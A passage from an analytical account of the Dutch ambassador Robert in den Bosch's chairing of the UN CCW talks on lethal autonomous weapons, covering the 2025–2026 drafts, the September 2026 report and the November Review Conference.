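Human Rights Watch asked him to restore the requirement and to ban weapons that lack meaningful human control. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing biased algorithms and the loss of human dignity. Article 36, drawing on the ICRC, argued that whether a person is a lawful target depends on the situation and can change, so it is difficult to express in a profile that a sensor can match.

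Other changes strengthened the text. Unlike the July draft, the December draft included a commitment not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This too was disputed, because it let states keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. Observers called this exception a loophole in January, and in den Bosch answered that he had taken it from the treaty banning cluster munitions. They replied that the context was different because that treaty had outlawed the weapon, and that he had left out its reporting obligations.

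Russia and the United States opposed any new binding law, arguing that existing law is sufficient. Humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, whatever its technology, and prohibits attacks on civilians and inherently indiscriminate weapons. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat existing obligations or add concepts, such as human control, that governments have never accepted as law. Pakistan answered in March 2026 that delegates should judge the proposed safeguards by whether they can meet present-day challenges, not by whether their wording already appears in law. The ICRC wanted the text to clarify how the general rules apply to autonomous weapons and to add specific measures.

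Among the sceptics, the United States, Australia and several allies had proposed their own articles based on existing law. In den Bosch nevertheless took from them the rule that a user must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects in an attack. He needed the sceptics' consent, but the text would add less to existing law if he followed it more closely.

### His public views and the Dutch position

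In den Bosch gave his clearest public warning in a Reuters interview published on 3 March 2026, during the session. He told Le Poidevin that if governments waited too long, "We will be overtaken by technological developments" (*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, 2026). He acknowledged that governments would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty, which was not part of his group's mandate. He said the Review Conference could still open negotiations on a protocol that November, but that without agreement there was a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere.

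He had expressed the same urgency, with more optimism, at a conference in Vienna in April 2024. In his statement, *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, he said "We can't work miracles", but he believed that tangible progress was possible because the important actors were taking part.

Although he saw the issue as urgent, he argued in New York in May 2025 that it was better to take extra time and reach a consensus "with everybody on board" than to accept a "relatively quick fix" with little support among militarily significant states. He said that many states, "if not all", were deeply interested in acquiring some of the capabilities that AI and LAWS promise, and that no military wants unpredictable weapons. His argument depends on whether the shared interest in predictable weapons is strong enough for the major powers to accept real limits. If it is not, waiting for them gives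 the technology more time to spread without rules. His critics at Reaching Critical Will held that consensus had worked as a veto for many years and that the talks should move elsewhere.

He did not call for a binding treaty in any of these remarks. When he discussed whether new law was needed, he generally reported the arguments on both sides, as a chair would be expected to.

The Netherlands supported the two-tier approach at the November 2023 meeting, before in den Bosch became chair, and he described autonomous weapons in his interview as a top priority for his country. The Netherlands did not join the 42 states in September 2025, although many of its European partners did. This may have been to protect his neutrality, but no explanation is on record. It did, however, submit a paper in 2025 with ten other European countries, including France and Germany, on the "human element", one of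 the main questions that in den Bosch was trying to settle as chair.

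## The September 2026 report and the decision that followed

### The final session

In den Bosch spent the summer of 2026 turning his rolling text into a report. In June he circulated and consulted member states and observers on a version without the five boxes. On 7 July he put this version in the conclusions of a draft final report, and in August he sent delegations a separate paper of possible rewordings and held three more consultations. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty. The ICRC urged governments not to weaken the text, although it wanted the treaty itself to go further.

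The session opened on Monday 31 August. In den Bosch told delegates that they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours and had to fulfil their mandate, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations machine transcript. He again skipped the general speeches. He asked delegates to show the outside world that Geneva could still negotiate, a sensitive point for an ambassador who had spent four years in the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament.

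Russia's delegate first returned to the subject of campaign groups, accepting the arrangements for their participation only as long as none of them accused a member state of anything or "politicised" the work. Otherwise, he said, the agreement on procedure would lapse. In den Bosch took note, promised a technical debate and moved on. Unlike in 2023, the dispute did not stop the formal meetings.

Delegates began with his suggested rewordings. By Wednesday they were debating legal reviews, the checks a government makes before fielding a weapon. According to a United Nations transcript of that meeting, Mexico defended the reviews as a way to settle in advance how forces could lawfully use a lethal autonomous weapon.

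In den Bosch issued a full revised draft on Thursday morning. He had deleted the paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring unlawful LAWS. According to the UN transcript of the meeting, he explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland saw the draft as a "possible landing zone" but also as the minimum for moving forward, and warned against further cuts. Canada and South Korea were ready to accept it as it stood.

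The United States liked the draft's overall approach but had legal concerns. Its delegate wanted the group to state existing legal rules accurately and make clear which passages were not law. He described this as a technical exercise, but it could determine how much of the text read as an obligation. In den Bosch, who had studied international law, agreed that the group had to get the law right but added "pas trop de zèle" (not too much zeal). He moved the paragraphs on human control from the formal debate to an informal meeting that evening because many delegations regarded them as a package.

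The group held no formal session on Friday morning, according to UNODA's meeting page. When in den Bosch reconvened the group, he read out how he understood the new characterisation of LAWS. Türkiye then put its reservations on record, which lets a government accept a text without accepting how others read it. Its delegate said the country would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant, direct human control over a weapon. She also said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

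In den Bosch then proposed to "stop the clock" and asked delegates to return at 7.30 that evening, according to the United Nations transcript. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that keeps the official date from changing when a meeting runs late. The delegates reached agreement overnight, The Hague Insider reported. The report is officially dated Friday 4 September.

### What the group agreed

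In den Bosch presented the report on 8 September to the committee preparing the Review Conference. He called it "a monumental result", according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the group had agreed on five subjects: the characterisation of LAWS, humanitarian law, control and human judgement, risk reduction, and accountability.

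Paragraph 25 characterises a LAWS as one or more weapons and other technical parts "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life". The three functions come from in den Bosch's December draft, but its central sentence did not mention loss of life. India, Israel and the United States had wanted to keep the lethal element.

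His explanation on the last afternoon limited the effect of this addition. He said the words "is capable of" apply to the whole sentence, so neither what a weapon was designed for nor its main function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. On his reading, a weapon that can kill remains a LAWS even when an army uses it only to destroy an unoccupied radar. A device that can only injure people or damage property would apparently not be a LAWS.

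He also addressed the old dispute over who chooses the target. A weapon is still a LAWS if people give it a category of targets and it decides which objects in that category to attack. This covers the tank-hunting drone that had worried the ICRC. The paragraph treats a "specific group of targets" differently, which In den Bosch defined as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular military formation. His explanation implies that a weapon sent against such a group is not a LAWS, which would probably exempt Israel's homing missile. But it may also exempt a weapon that chooses which vehicles to strike within a column picked out by an officer.

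In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari judged the result a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the parts of a LAWS to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that the later wording, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, so it is hard to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. Governments might then have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

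In den Bosch had told the group on 31 August that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old one and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. His assurance supports a narrower reading than Sari's, but a government that prefers Sari's can cite the text itself.

The group affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to LAWS and kept the two-tier approach. One prohibition in the July draft bars the use of LAWS when users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law requires. The ICRC considered this prohibition essential because it applies the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to autonomous weapons. Türkiye, which is not a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, insisted that every "must" in the text referred only to obligations a state already had.

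The report requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of LAWS complies with the law. The word order matters because the phrase does not say who or what exercises the control. In den Bosch had written "human judgement and control" in December, and the United States had rejected "human control" in March. During the last week, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked him to link "human" to both nouns. The American and Turkish delegates nevertheless referred to "control and human judgment", while Italy and France still described the requirement as human control.

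According to Italy, people can exercise this control "directly or indirectly". In den Bosch had raised the question of direct or indirect control in a paper the year before, and Italy's answer allows for decisions that people make well before an attack. Much then depends on the accompanying measures, because almost any weapon is under indirect human control in some sense.

The measures to reduce risk apply throughout a weapon's life, from development to use. They include legal reviews and are based on a requirement that people can understand how a LAWS may be used and what effects it is likely to have. In den Bosch had softened this requirement on 3 September, arguing that a state can ensure that it is possible to understand a weapon, but not that someone does.

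By July he had also restored the requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which he had dropped in December. Some delegations still objected that such terms were not part of humanitarian law. In the September revision he apparently kept the requirement and added an explanation of what it meant for LAWS.

On accountability, states were to set up effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations under the December draft. In den Bosch reduced the equivalent passage to what he considered its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". France said on 8 September that the group still had to work out how accountability would function in practice.

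### What it left out

Austria's delegate complained on 8 September that a few delegations, which he did not name, had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The final report omitted several passages that were in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025.

| December 2025 draft | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| States shall not manufacture, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law | In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September |
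| States should restrict the use of LAWS to "military objects" | He had removed it by July |
| States should review significant modifications to existing LAWS | France listed it as missing on 8 September |
| A LAWS should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention | France listed it as missing on 8 September |
| States should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" | Panama listed it as missing on 8 September |

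The rule on mission parameters seems to have been dropped very late, since Türkiye was still explaining how it understood that passage on Friday afternoon. For example, the rule would have stopped a weapon from widening its own search area or adding a new type of target through machine learning during a mission. The missing rule on modifications concerns a related problem, because a software update can change how a weapon selects targets long after lawyers have approved the weapon. The United States said the group had simply needed more time to decide when and how states should review such changes.

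The ICRC had objected most strongly to the loss of the limit on targets. It understood the December wording to confine LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects, such as a civilian bus carrying soldiers, are lawful targets only for a time, and a weapon that recognises the bus may strike after the soldiers have left. The ICRC also wanted a ban on LAWS that target people, which the December draft had also lacked.

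### How governments and critics received the report

Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the agreement on 5 September and called it an important step that the Netherlands had "helped shape" as chair, according to The Express Tribune. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) saw the agreement as evidence that diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. The Italian statement also described Robert in den Bosch as the Dutch permanent representative, so he apparently still held his post in Geneva that month.

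On 8 September almost every delegation thanked him, including those that disagreed about the report's value. The United States called the report a significant accomplishment and credited him with an "instrumental role" in it. Its delegate singled out the characterisation, which had "long eluded" the group, and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. The United Kingdom praised his "exceptional leadership". India considered the elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" but warned against stigmatising new technologies.

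Russia welcomed the report, joined the consensus on it, and hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it. But its position on regulation had not changed, and it gave no sign that it would accept a treaty. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, thought that LAWS could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.

Governments that wanted stronger rules were disappointed. Austria said the level of ambition was "quite below our expectations", although it thought the common understanding was no small achievement. Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central to a future instrument. Panama found "very important gaps", including the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

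Human Rights Watch objected in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria and Switzerland took much the same view, so they did not reject the report despite their disappointment.

In den Bosch had anticipated these complaints in his presentation. He said he knew that each delegation felt it had made "challenging concessions", but that this was not a loss and did not mean the work was complete. He described the report as a milestone in a continuing process. This answers the charge that the text is incomplete, which he did not deny. It answers Austria's complaint about late deletions less well, because a government that had blocked a passage in September could block it again in later talks under the same rule.

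He then set out the group's two recommendations. The first was that the Review Conference should "consider and endorse" the elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, a reservation that was essential for Türkiye. The second was that the conference should decide by consensus how the group would continue its work. As he had planned since March, neither recommendation mentioned negotiations. He ended by offering his support as outgoing chair and "in my national capacity".

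### The Review Conference and the new mandate

The main question for November was whether the next mandate would allow states to negotiate a treaty. Of the more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, 66 belonged to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Those 66 were just over half of the CCW's members but could not impose a mandate on the rest.

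Governments outlined their preferences on 8 September. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and complete a protocol, and argued that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week. South Africa also wanted negotiations but opposed moving them outside the CCW. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. Panama doubted that more discussions were worth the cost and proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it merely repeated its old mandate.

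Russia and India preferred further discussions. India suggested that states use them to exchange experience of applying the agreed elements at home. The United States proposed a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on particular legal and technical issues. Its delegate said that developing an instrument would require even more detailed work than before. The US plan could have produced a better text, but it would also have postponed the decision on whether the text would be binding. France favoured negotiations but was prepared to accept another mandate if consensus required it.

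The conference opened on 16 November under Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, and ended early on Saturday 21 November after a night of negotiations. By then nearly 100 countries had called for negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The United States and others opposed a specific mandate for these negotiations, and the conference did not adopt one.

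It agreed instead that states would start drafting an international instrument on LAWS over the next two years, Thöni said in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The headline of Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) gives 2028 as the target year. The Swiss foreign ministry's announcement, which Ziegler reproduces, refers to "an instrument" and does not call it legally binding, so the outcome could still be a protocol or a political declaration.

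The ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. It goes further than the 2023 mandate, which only allowed the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument. But it is a modest result compared with the treaty negotiations that most CCW members wanted. In March, in den Bosch had told Reuters that a decision to open negotiations on a protocol was still possible, and the mandate falls short of that too. It does keep the United States, Russia and China in the talks, which he had considered worth extra time.

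No source records what in den Bosch said or did at the Review Conference, or who will chair the drafting.
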